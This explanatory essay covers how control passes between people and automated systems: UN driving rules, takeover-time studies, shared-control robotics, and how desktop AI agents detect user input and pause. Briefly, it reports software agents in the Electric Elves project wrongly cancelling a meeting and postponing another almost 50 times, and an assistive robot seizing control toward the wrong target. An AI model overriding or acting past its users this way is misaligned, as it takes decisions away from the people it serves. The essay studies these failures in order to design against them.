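In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative said the draft rules rely more on manufacturers' safety management, safety arguments and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. This lets manufacturers use better sensors as they appear, but could make it harder to compare one car's detection with another's.

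The Alliance for Automotive Innovation raised a related complaint about a parallel global regulation. The draft required the car to check that the user was "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance supported the principle but wanted clearer definitions, and took "correctly seated" to mean neither reclined nor too far from the controls. It also warned that continuous gaze tracking may conflict with US state laws on biometric privacy. Carmakers have an interest in flexible rules, but the complaint about definitions seems fair. An inspector can more easily check whether a car warns a driver after 30 seconds without evidence of availability than whether it correctly recognises that someone is awake.

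### Telling a person's input from the agent's

The torque sensor in a car sits between the driver's hands and the steering motor, so it can distinguish the driver's torque from the motor's. A desktop operating system normally merges the events from every mouse, keyboard and program into one stream. An agent that yields to its user needs to know where a click came from, though other applications may not.

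On Windows, a program can generate key presses and clicks with a system function called SendInput. Another program can install a low-level hook, which is code that Windows runs for each keyboard or mouse event before passing the event on. Windows sets an "injected" flag on events that came from software, and the hook can read this flag. An agent could therefore ignore flagged events and treat the rest as a person's.

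This rule fails for some users. On-screen keyboards, voice-control programs and remote-support tools may also inject events, so an agent that ignored every flagged event could ignore a disabled user trying to stop it. A better method is for the agent to label its own events, using the extra value that SendInput accepts with each event and that the hook can read. The agent can then treat any unlabelled event as possibly a person's, though it will sometimes yield to another program.

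An agent can also produce events that look physical. If it operates a virtual machine through an emulated keyboard, Windows inside that machine receives the key presses as if they came from hardware. The agent's program then has to record what it sent and compare that with what arrived.

On a Mac, software can attach an event source to each event it creates, and the event can carry the sending program's process number and a label chosen by the program's developer. macOS also keeps one record of input state for hardware alone and another for the whole login session, including events from software, so a program can check how long ago the last hardware key press occurred without counting synthetic ones.

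A simple script can detect a moved mouse just by remembering where it last put the pointer and checking whether the pointer is still there. This method misses keystrokes and any clicks that don't move the pointer.

### Idle timers and an early pausing script

An idle timer measures the time since the last input, and if that exceeds a limit, the program treats the person as inactive. Windows provides the time of the last input in the current session, but synthetic events can update it too. If an agent clicks every two seconds, a 15-second timer will never run out, even if the person left an hour ago. The agent needs a timer that only the person's input resets.

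An early example of a script pausing for a person comes from SikuliX, a tool that automates desktop tasks by recognising images on the screen. In Launchpad's *[request] option to lock mouse movement+click to prevent user from interrupting*, a thread on a bug-tracking site, a user asked for a way to lock the mouse while a script ran, because anyone who moved it at a critical moment could make the script fail. Another user, whose scripts controlled the mouse almost continuously, did not want to "hijack the user's screen" and posted a patch that paused the script's mouse movements when someone moved the mouse. The movements continued after the mouse had been still for 15 seconds, a delay that users could change.

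The project never adopted a complete lock on user actions. A 2020 update on Launchpad ruled one out and suggested that only some filtering and detection of real mouse and keyboard input might become available.

An idle timer measures only the time since the last input, so it can't distinguish someone who is reading from someone who has left, and no single delay suits both. Someone who moves the pointer aside to read a long paragraph may touch nothing for 20 seconds, and with the 15-second delay, the script will start moving the pointer again while they read. If someone bumps the mouse on the way out of the room, the script waits 15 seconds unnecessarily.

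### How current agents respond to presence and absence

Products differ in how they interpret a person's activity. Claude treats it as a reason to wait. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude works in background windows on macOS 15 or later, doesn't take over the pointer or keyboard, and "generally waits" if the user is in the middle of typing. The user probably doesn't want to take over Claude's task and may just be writing an email, so Claude pauses briefly but keeps the task.

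The guide does not specify how long a pause in typing ends the wait, and the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. Claude asks for permission the first time a task needs the full screen in each session. Users can also choose a "Full control" setting, in which Claude takes over the screen as it works. Collisions are more likely in this setting, so reliable detection would matter more.

Codex treats local input during locked use as a possible intrusion, so it relocks the Mac and waits for a manual unlock. The owner starts such a task from another device, so the person at the keyboard may be a stranger. OpenAI limits automatic unlocking to active tasks for the same reason. Codex has to exclude its own clicks from this check, or it would lock itself out as soon as it began work. It does not need to determine the person's intent, because relocking is safe whether they are a thief or a curious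 colleague.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a safeguard called Watch Mode. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), once the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI wanted users to supervise these tasks, partly to guard against mistakes and malicious instructions hidden in web pages. It said at launch that it might revise Watch Mode.

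Watch Mode avoids one of the problems with idle timers because the agent's browser runs remotely, so its clicks need not pass through the user's own mouse. But activity is only a rough sign of supervision. A user who watches every step without touching the mouse or keyboard may count as inactive, and one who scrolls idly during a phone call may count as present. Cars have the same problem because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without watching the road, which is one reason to add a camera.

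### Choosing how much input is enough

Any detector of human input can produce false detections, where the system yields to someone who did not want control, such as a person who bumped the mouse, and missed detections, where it fails to yield to someone who did. Lowering the detection threshold reduces missed detections but increases false ones, so the best setting depends on how often each situation occurs and how much harm each error does.

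Suppose a desktop user bumps the mouse six times a day and tries to take over twice. A sensitive detector responds to 95% of the bumps and 99% of the takeover attempts, while a strict one responds to 10% of the bumps and 80% of the attempts. Each false detection pauses the agent for 15 seconds, as in the SikuliX patch. All these figures are assumed for the example.

| Per day | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
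|---|---|---|
| False detections | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| Time lost to needless pauses | 86 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Missed attempts to take over | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The sensitive detector wastes about 77 more seconds a day but misses 0.38 fewer attempts. It is the better choice if a missed attempt is worse than losing about 200 seconds (77 ÷ 0.38). Repairing a spreadsheet that mixes two people's edits could easily take longer than that, and a payment can't be recalled in that time. For most office work, the agent should probably yield readily.

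Codex's relocking is an exception to the assumption that false detections do little harm. If a cat walking across the keyboard triggers it, the task may have to wait until the owner comes home. High sensitivity is still reasonable in this case, because a missed detection could leave a stranger at an unlocked computer.

In a car, false and missed detections can both be deadly. If a driver's knee knocks the wheel while they are reading and the car hands over control, nobody is steering. At 130 km/h the car travels 72 m in the two seconds it might take them to look up and grab the wheel. If the driver steers to avoid debris that the sensors missed and the car doesn't respond, it may drive straight into it. Requiring a push to last 0.3 seconds longer filters out many knocks, but at that speed the car travels about 11 m further before responding to a real override.

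Regulation 157 therefore combines several signals instead of relying on a single force threshold. A knee can turn the wheel without gripping the rim, and a driver who is reading can turn it without looking at the road. The combination works only if the sensors fail for different reasons. If the car infers both grip and turning from the same torque sensor, a firm knee may pass both checks. Gaze detection can also fail, for instance when low sun blinds the camera, so it makes sense that the regulation uses attentiveness to adjust the steering threshold and does not let the car ignore every driver it classifies as inattentive.

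A graded response can also reduce the time lost to false detections. The car responds this way when it meets the indicator with a takeover request and keeps driving. A desktop agent could pause at the first unexplained movement and hand over the task only if the person then types or clicks. If a needless pause lasted one second instead of 15, the sensitive detector in the example would be the better choice whenever a missed attempt wasted more than about 13 seconds.

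## Deciding who should be in control

Once a machine has detected that a person wants control, it can arbitrate by switching or by blending. Under switching, one party has control at a time, as when a driver's turn of the wheel ends automated driving. Under blending, both parties' commands affect every movement. Blending suits continuous control, such as steering a robot arm or a powered wheelchair. Desktop agents mostly have to switch, because discrete commands such as "save" and "delete" can't be blended. A protective stop needs no arbitration, since the robot has to stop regardless of what the person intends.

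### Blending two commands

The simplest blend is a weighted average:

$$u = (1 - a)\,u_{human} + a\,u_{robot}$$

Here $u_{human}$ is the person's command, $u_{robot}$ is the command the robot would choose, and the weight $a$ runs from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the robot does). Suppose a person pushes a joystick to move a robot's hand left at 10 cm/s, but the robot would move it forward at 10 cm/s. With $a$ = 0.3, the hand moves left at 7 cm/s and forward at 3 cm/s.

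To choose its own command, the robot has to infer the person's goal, such as which object on a table they want. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, conclude that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is. A simple measure of confidence is

$$c = \max(0,\ 1 - d/D)$$

where $d$ is the distance left to the predicted target and $D$ is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If $D$ is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm from the target and 0.75 at 10 cm.

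Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* compared two ways of raising the weight $a$ with confidence. Eight students used their arm movements to guide a robot towards the farther of two objects. In the timid mode, assistance increased with confidence up to a maximum but never took control away from the student. In the aggressive mode, the robot took control once confidence passed a threshold. For half of the tasks, the researchers made the robot head for whichever object was closer, which at first was the wrong one.

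Every student finished hard tasks faster with aggressive assistance when the robot had the right target, but timid assistance was significantly faster when it had the wrong one. Aggressive assistance took 19.4 seconds longer overall, but the robot was wrong in half the tasks, probably far more often than it would be in any usable product. Some students preferred timid assistance on easy tasks, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. After seeing the robot make a mistake, students distrusted aggressive assistance and could not tell from the robot's movements whether it was right.

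Measuring confidence by distance has another weakness. If the software measures $d$ from the robot's hand, the robot's own movement counts as evidence for the software's guess, so each movement towards the wrong object raises confidence in that object.

### When the average of two safe routes is unsafe

Blending can also fail when both parties have a good plan. Suppose a powered wheelchair is heading for the middle of a pillar, and its centre has to pass at least 0.5 m to the left or right of that point to avoid a collision. The person steers to pass 0.8 m to the left, and the software steers to pass 0.8 m to the right. With equal weights, the chair drives straight into the pillar. Any value of $a$ between about 0.19 and 0.81 causes a collision. Outside that range, one party has nearly all the control.

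Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, attributes the problem to the order of the calculation. The software chooses its single best route before averaging it with the person's command, so it has already discarded the left-hand route that both could have accepted. He proves that the average is the best compromise when the person and the software each have one preferred route with some room for variation around it, but generally not when either has several separate options.

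His alternative keeps all the safe routes and chooses the one with the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the person's apparent intention. In the pillar example, the software would help the person go left. The paper is mathematical, with no experiments, so it doesn't show how well software could estimate all these routes in a real crowd.

Another remedy is to give the person more control at decision points, such as when there are two ways round an obstacle. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) represent each option as a bell-shaped distribution over directions of travel. Several separate peaks indicate a decision point, and the robot learns by trial and error to yield more control there. The person can then choose a side and leave more of the steering to the robot afterwards.

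### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that waits until it is confident about the goal gives no help at the start of a movement, even when the same movement would help with every likely goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) addresses this by treating the person's goal as hidden and assigning a probability to each possible goal. The software updates these probabilities with each joystick input, favouring goals that the input would help reach efficiently. It bases them only on the person's inputs, so the robot's own movements can't reinforce its guess.

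The software then chooses the movement $m$ with the lowest expected cost:

$$\text{expected cost}(m) = \sum_g P(g)\,C_g(m)$$

$P(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, and $C_g(m)$ is the cost of reaching that goal after making the movement. Suppose a cup is on the left and a block is on the right, and the probability that the cup is the goal is 70%. Moving forward leaves a cost of 8 for either object. Moving left leaves a cost of 7 for the cup but 11 for the block, so the expected cost of moving left is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 11 = 8.2. The robot therefore moves forward, and turns left only once the probability of the cup passes 75%.

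An exact solution would have to account for everything the person might reveal later, which takes too much computation. Hindsight optimisation simplifies this by assuming that the robot will learn the true goal immediately after its next movement, so the robot never moves just to test what the person wants. The objective also penalises departures from the person's command.

Ten people with robotics experience tried hindsight optimisation and a conventional blend, which helped only when the hand was near an object. They used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. Hindsight optimisation was significantly faster (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and required significantly less joystick input (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021).

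Even so, the participants tended to prefer the blend. On a scale from 1 (prefer the blend) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), the average was 2.9. Asked how much they would like to use each system, they gave the blend 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. Neither difference was statistically significant, and ten people are too few to establish which system people prefer. But participants knew that hindsight optimisation was quicker, and one still complained of "feeling it has a mind of it's own".

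The recordings may explain why people's preferences differed. Some people who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the work and only corrected its direction, while those who preferred the blend often pushed against the robot. The mathematical model assumes that people steer as if they had no assistance, which fits neither group well. Javdani and colleagues suggest learning a separate cost function for each user.

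### Deciding how long to wait for a person

When a machine hands control to a person, it has to allow for the person not responding. A research group at the University of Southern California discovered this in 2000 with Electric Elves, a set of software agents that rescheduled meetings and handled other office chores for the group's members. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes how each agent learned from examples when to leave a decision to its user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

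The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Their solution was a transfer-of-control strategy, which plans a sequence of transfers in advance. For example, the strategy H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, then returns the decision to the agent. A strategy can also buy time, for instance by postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. The expected value of asking a person and taking the decision back after time $T$ is

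$$EU(T) = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + [Q_A - W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

$Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, $W(t)$ is the penalty for waiting until time $t$, and $P(t)$ describes how likely the human is to answer at time $t$. The first part covers the case where the human answers in time, and the second covers the case where the agent decides after the limit.

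Suppose the person's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. The expected gain from waiting another minute is then 4 times the chance that the person answers in that minute. Users at their workstations took an average of five minutes to respond, so the chance is about 0.2 and the gain about 0.8. Users on a handheld device took an average of an hour, so the gain is about 0.07. If each minute of waiting reduces the decision's value by 0.5, the agent should wait for the user at the workstation but decide immediately for the user with the handheld.

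If the chance of an answer and the loss per minute of waiting both stay constant, this comparison never changes, so an agent that is right to start waiting should wait indefinitely. A time limit makes sense when the loss per minute grows. Once several people are sitting in the meeting room and the loss exceeds 0.8 per minute, the agent should take the decision back.

Agents using such strategies monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months. For most users, the agents made at least half of the postponements without asking, and the cost function effectively ruled out postponing any meeting a fourth time. The agents were in real use, but only by the researchers' own group. The strategies also depended on the researchers' estimates of decision quality and waiting costs.

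### Putting a price on each switch

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents a more recent model that includes the cost of switching control. Either the person or the machine has control at each moment. $H$ is now the cost to the person of taking over, such as the effort of redirecting their attention, and $A$ is the cost to the machine of arranging a transfer. $\Delta$ is the expected future cost of leaving the machine in control minus that of having the person in control.

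While the machine has control, there are three options, whose costs are easiest to compare with those of a person who already has control:

- **The machine keeps control**, at an extra cost of $\Delta$.
- **The person tries to override it**, at a cost of $H$. This works with probability $p$, so the expected extra cost is $H + (1 - p)\Delta$.
- **Both agree to a handover**, which always works and costs $H + A$.

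An override is therefore better than leaving the machine in control when $\Delta$ is at least $H/p$. An agreed handover is better than an override when $\Delta$ exceeds $A/(1 - p)$. With $H$ = 2, $A$ = 3 and $p$ = 0.5, these thresholds are 4 and 6. The table lists directly calculated costs as a check on both thresholds.

| Δ | Machine keeps control | Person tries to override | Agreed handover | Cheapest option |
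|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 | 5 | Machine keeps control |
| 5 | 5 | 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 | 5 | Override |
| 8 | 8 | 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 | 5 | Agreed handover |

If $p$ rises to 0.8, the thresholds become 2.5 and 15. A smaller advantage then justifies an override, and an agreed handover is rarely worthwhile.

If $p$ is below $H/(H + A)$, which is 0.4 in this example, overriding never has the lowest penalty, and the published rule is wrong. With $p$ = 0.2, the rule has the machine hand over when $\Delta$ exceeds 3.75, but the machine should keep control until $\Delta$ reaches 5, the penalty for a handover.

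In this paper, $p$ is the likelihood that the person intervenes when the machine has not asked them to. In a companion paper, Banik and Hovakimyan's *Flip-Team* (2026), it is the probability that an attempted override succeeds, given delays and the design of the interface. The formula fits the companion paper's definition better because it counts the full cost $H$ even when control doesn't change hands, and someone who never tried to intervene would not incur that cost. The difference matters in practice because an alert may help when the person is inattentive but not when the override button is unreliable.

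The main experiment simulated a small drone descending to a target height in 30 steps of a tenth of a second. The simulated person corrected errors faster than the machine did, but at a higher cost. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

| Rule | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching model | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Person always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
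| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Person in control only while the error exceeds a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The switching model had a 6% lower cost than leaving the person in control and an 11% lower cost than leaving the machine in control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which its results contradict. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute the fixed-limit rule's poor result to unnecessary switches, but the rule switched about half as often as their model. It more likely did poorly because it switched at the wrong times.

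The companion paper simulated a car keeping to its lane and compared upper bounds on the cost from any starting position of a given size. The model reduced this bound by 18.65% compared with leaving the machine in control, but by only about 1% compared with leaving the person in control. Leaving the person in control throughout would therefore have given nearly all the benefit in that example.

Neither paper ran tests with real people, and both sets of simulations gave the model the true value of $p$. A real system would have to estimate $p$, perhaps from how often people had intervened before.

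### Preventing rapid switching

A rule with one threshold can pass control back and forth repeatedly. Suppose a drone gives control to its operator when the height error exceeds 1 m and takes it back when the error falls below 1 m. The operator reduces the error to 0.98 m, the drone takes over and lets it drift to 1.02 m, and the operator gets control again. Slight noise in the height sensor can have the same effect even if the drone hardly moves. The operator may be correcting a movement that the drone is already correcting, and may no longer know who has control.

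Engineers often prevent this with hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for yielding and resuming. The drone could yield at an error of 1 m and resume only below 0.5 m, so small fluctuations around either value would not cause repeated switches. The 2026 switching model produces such a gap from its costs. With $H$ = 2, $A$ = 3 and $p$ = 0.5, an override becomes worthwhile when $\Delta$ reaches 4, but control returns to the machine only when $\Delta$ falls to −5. A wide gap may leave the less suitable party in control for longer.

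A minimum hold time is simpler. The SikuliX patch used a 15-second hold that restarted with each mouse movement. The hold should only delay the machine from resuming, since a person who has just let the machine resume may notice a mistake a moment later and need control back immediately.

Another option is to require a deliberate action from the person before the machine resumes, as UNECE does after hard braking. This prevents rapid switching almost completely, but the machine stays idle if the person forgets to restart it. It is a good choice when an unexpected restart could hurt someone, but less suitable for an agent that might pause dozens of times a day.

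### Should the person always win?

All these methods let the machine estimate who should have control. The alternative is a fixed rule that the person always wins.

The best case for optimising is that people make mistakes, and some of their inputs are not decisions. A startled driver may jerk the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane, and a fixed rule would make the car follow that input. UN Regulation No. 157 lets the car resist in such a case. Trautman considers an operator who steers into an obstacle. Simply blending the operator's input with the machine's requires an extra rule to override the operator, while his method looks for a safe route close to the one the operator seemed to want. Optimising can also give people more control where their judgement matters most, as Oh and colleagues do at decision points.

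The strongest argument for the fixed rule is that the machine judges the person using the same sensors and model that may be at fault. If a car's sensors have missed debris, its software counts only the drawbacks of the driver's swerve, so it may resist with high confidence just when it most needs correcting. A mild version of this happened in the experiment with aggressive assistance, when the robot took control and headed for the wrong object.

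The switching model can't represent a disagreement about goals, because it gives the person and machine the same cost to minimise. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that a person who consistently overrides the machine more often than the model's threshold may be intervening too much, and that designers could build trust in the machine. But a person correcting a bad machine would also override it often, so designers would need to check who was right before discouraging the interventions.

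A fixed rule is also easier to learn and to test. An inspector can check that the brake pedal always overrides the machine, but can't check that the machine correctly estimates the driver's intention in every situation. Predictability may partly explain why participants in Javdani's study tended to prefer the slower system.

The disagreement is largely about whether the machine can recognise when its decision would be better than the person's. This is plausible when several sensors have detected a vehicle it is about to hit, because almost nobody wants to crash. It is much less plausible when the machine has to infer what the person wants. Most conflicts on a desktop are of this kind, since a user who stops an agent from sending an email may have changed their mind. A computer-use agent should therefore yield to the user, even if this sometimes loses useful work. Research on the off-switch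 game examines when an agent would have its own reason to defer.

Designers can also combine the approaches by having the machine optimise within fixed limits. Users of Electric Elves could forbid their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, or from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. The software then found the best strategy that obeyed these limits. If the limits ruled out every action in some situation, the agent also had to avoid any earlier action that might lead there. Mirsky and colleagues recommend extending such constraints to the tools and resources that current AI agents use, and argue that agents should still respect the limits their users have chosen as they become more autonomous.

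## Giving a driver enough time to take over

The office agents in Electric Elves could give a colleague five minutes to make a decision. A car at 130 km/h covers about 36 m every second, so it can usually give a driver only seconds to take over. To set that time, designers need to know how long drivers take to respond and what the car will do if they don't.

### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose the driver of a Level 3 car is watching a film on the dashboard display when the car approaches roadworks and sounds a takeover request. The driver looks up after 0.8 s, has both hands on the wheel after 1.6 s, and begins to steer into the next lane after 2.9 s. The takeover time is 2.9 s. If the time budget is 10 s, the driver has 7.1 s left to complete the lane change.

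Some researchers would end the takeover time at 1.6 s. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, traces the disagreement over the endpoint to an ISO standard that ends the takeover time at the start of manual driving. Some studies take this to mean the first contact with the controls, such as a hand on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

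Drivers reach for the wheel largely by reflex, and the timing hardly changes from one situation to another, according to research that Liang and colleagues cite. But they take longer to choose between braking and changing lanes when traffic is heavy. Researchers who time only the first contact with the wheel may therefore conclude that traffic makes little difference.

The thresholds for deliberate input are also imperfect. A driver who grabs the wheel clumsily may accidentally turn it 2 degrees, while one who rightly decides to stay in lane on a straight road may not reach either threshold for several seconds.

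### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of measured takeover times, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with an overall mean of 2.72 s. Only five of the studies used a real car, and nearly all the others used simulators.

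The range is so wide partly because the tasks were so different. In one study, participants had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and took an average of 0.87 s. In another, the takeover request started a 60-second countdown, and participants took an average of almost 20 s.

To isolate the effect of each factor, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study. The table gives the average differences.

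| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Driver using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Driver doing a visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Takeover request given, instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover, instead of first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
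| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 s for each | Four or five |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Four or five |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Four or five |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s | Four or five |

Drivers given more time take longer to take over, mainly because they have no reason to rush. They may check the mirrors or adjust their seating position first. Part of the effect also comes from how the experiments measure takeover time. If the car will hit an obstacle after five seconds, nobody can record a takeover time of eight seconds, and the published averages leave out participants who never responded.

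Holding a device delays a takeover because the driver has to put it away and move their arms back to the controls, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the alert. The size of the delay is uncertain, but a statistical model of all 520 average takeover times, which adjusts for other differences between the studies, estimates it at about 0.56 s in an urgent takeover. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld activities wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

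A driver watching a film can easily miss a warning light, so a takeover request needs sound or vibration. Refining the alert further seems to make little difference to takeover time. Alerts that indicated the direction of the hazard had almost no effect on that time, though they may still help drivers choose the right response.

The effect of practice suggests that these averages are too low for ordinary drivers. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers came from people who had already taken over a few minutes earlier. Someone who owns a Level 3 car may go months without a takeover request.

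Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may also be more cautious and take over sooner than they need to.

Individual drivers vary much more than these group averages do. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, takeovers in non-critical conditions took between 1.9 and 25.7 s (cited in Wang and Zhou, 2026, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*). The times alone don't show whether the slowest drivers were unable to respond sooner or were just finishing what they were doing.

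Takeover times can also be much shorter. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars. The drivers were presumably testing the cars and watching for faults, so the figure doesn't show that ordinary drivers respond faster on the road than in a simulator.

### Why the average is a poor design target

Takeover times have a long right tail, because a few drivers take far longer than the rest while nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Its percentiles are

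$$t_p = m\,e^{\sigma z_p}$$

where $m$ is the median, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and $z_p$ is the matching point on a standard bell curve, such as 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 2.326 for the 99th.

For example, if the median is 2.5 s and $\sigma$ is 0.6, the mean is 3.0 s, the 95th percentile is 6.7 s and the 99th is 10.1 s. The table gives the share of takeovers that would exceed each time budget.

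| Time budget | Takeovers that take longer | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s (the mean) | 38% | 108 m |
| 5 s | 12% | 181 m |
| 7 s | 4% | 253 m |
| 10 s | 1% | 361 m |

If a car gave drivers only the mean takeover time, more than a third of takeovers would be unfinished when that time ran out. Covering 99% of takeovers requires more than three times the mean, so a car travelling at 130 km/h has to detect the problem at least 361 m ahead. Neither of these times includes completing a manoeuvre after the driver's first input.

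Anything that slows the typical driver slows the slowest drivers more. If holding a phone raised the median takeover time to 3.5 s and $\sigma$ stayed the same, the mean would rise by 1.2 s, but the 99th percentile would rise by 4 s, to 14.1 s. Similarly, in the published studies, conditions with a longer average takeover time usually had a wider spread (r = 0.82).

Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set safe time budgets, because crashes depend on extreme cases. They also argue that a short average should not necessarily be a goal, since drivers respond quickly when they have little time. A carmaker could reduce its average takeover time just by warning drivers later. To give drivers enough time, Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that see further ahead and communication between vehicles.

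A driver who has lost consciousness cannot take over, however long the car waits. Once the time allowed is long enough for nearly every driver who can respond, the car needs a safe fallback action for those who don't take over in time.

### The ten-second minimum in UN rules

The 2023 text of United Nations Regulation No. 157 requires a car that keeps its own lane to give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", its fallback action. The table shows the sequence for a car travelling at 130 km/h.

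| Time after the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Alerts the driver and continues driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the alert |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the fallback action and switches on the hazard lights |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill, if it began braking at 10 s and slowed by 4 m/s² throughout |

The car may slow down during the first ten seconds, but it must not normally stop unless something is in its way. In the fallback action, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², apart from very brief harder braking to get the driver's attention. It must choose the stopping place that minimises risk, and change lanes to reach it if the system can. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. The driver can take over at any point during the manoeuvre.

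After the car stops, it can't move off without manual input, and the driver can't switch the system on again until they restart the engine. This is stricter than the rule for resuming driver assistance after hard braking. It probably makes sense, because a driver who failed to respond for that long may be ill or asleep.

How early the car must issue the demand depends on the cause. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if nobody takes over. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m in the first ten seconds after the demand and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s², so it must issue the demand at least 524 m before the exit. For unplanned events, such as missing lane markings or bad weather, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

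The car has to keep driving safely during the ten seconds, and if a collision becomes imminent, it must brake or swerve by itself. In many simulator studies, by contrast, the automation will hit an obstacle unless the driver acts. A driver who takes 12 seconds to respond would crash in such an experiment, but a car that meets the regulation would normally just be slowing down by then.

Severe failures, such as a loss of power or brake failure, are an exception. The car may then begin its fallback action immediately, and it might no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements. A quick takeover matters most in these cases, which should be very rare.

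### What the 2026 rules change

In June 2026, a UN forum approved automated-driving rules that cover both systems that rely on a person and systems that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT's guide to the parallel global regulation, calls the first group ADSF-1 and the second ADSF-2. An ADSF-1 system needs a fallback user, who must resume driving when the system signals them to.

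The system has to check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control, partly to prevent mode confusion. If there is no fallback user, or the user doesn't respond, the vehicle has to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. Regulation 157 already requires similar behaviour from lane-keeping systems, so a fallback user may notice little difference on a motorway. These duties now also apply to other kinds of automated driving, which is the bigger change.

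The drafters did not settle how the fallback action should differ between systems with a fallback user and those without one. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an April proposal, sought to correct a suggestion in the accompanying guidance that systems without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. It said that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules. Another April proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended leaving the subject to the next phase of work and removing an explanation of the differences, because the drafting group had not fully explored them.

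### Fast takeovers and safe takeovers

A fast takeover can be hazardous. A driver who wrenches the wheel after 1.5 s has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes smoothly after 4 s. Several studies in Zhang and colleagues' collection found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

Researchers therefore also measure takeover quality. A common measure is time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30 m gap closing at 10 m/s gives a time to collision of three seconds. Other measures include the hardest braking, the sideways acceleration, and how well the driver stays in the lane. Some studies also record heart rate or ask drivers how stressful the takeover was.

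These measures can conflict. Braking as hard as possible keeps the time to collision long, which counted as a good takeover in one study, but according to another, abrupt braking is unpleasant for the driver. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes but no agreed standard for combining them. Researchers studying the same takeovers could therefore recommend different time budgets.

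A car can check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road before it hands over control, but Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* that these signs correlate only weakly with a safe takeover. Their model is meant to predict takeover quality in the first few seconds from what the driver does. It estimates the driver's errors in judging distance, strong aversion to objects that approach quickly, and delay between deciding and acting, and updates these estimates as the driver steers and brakes.

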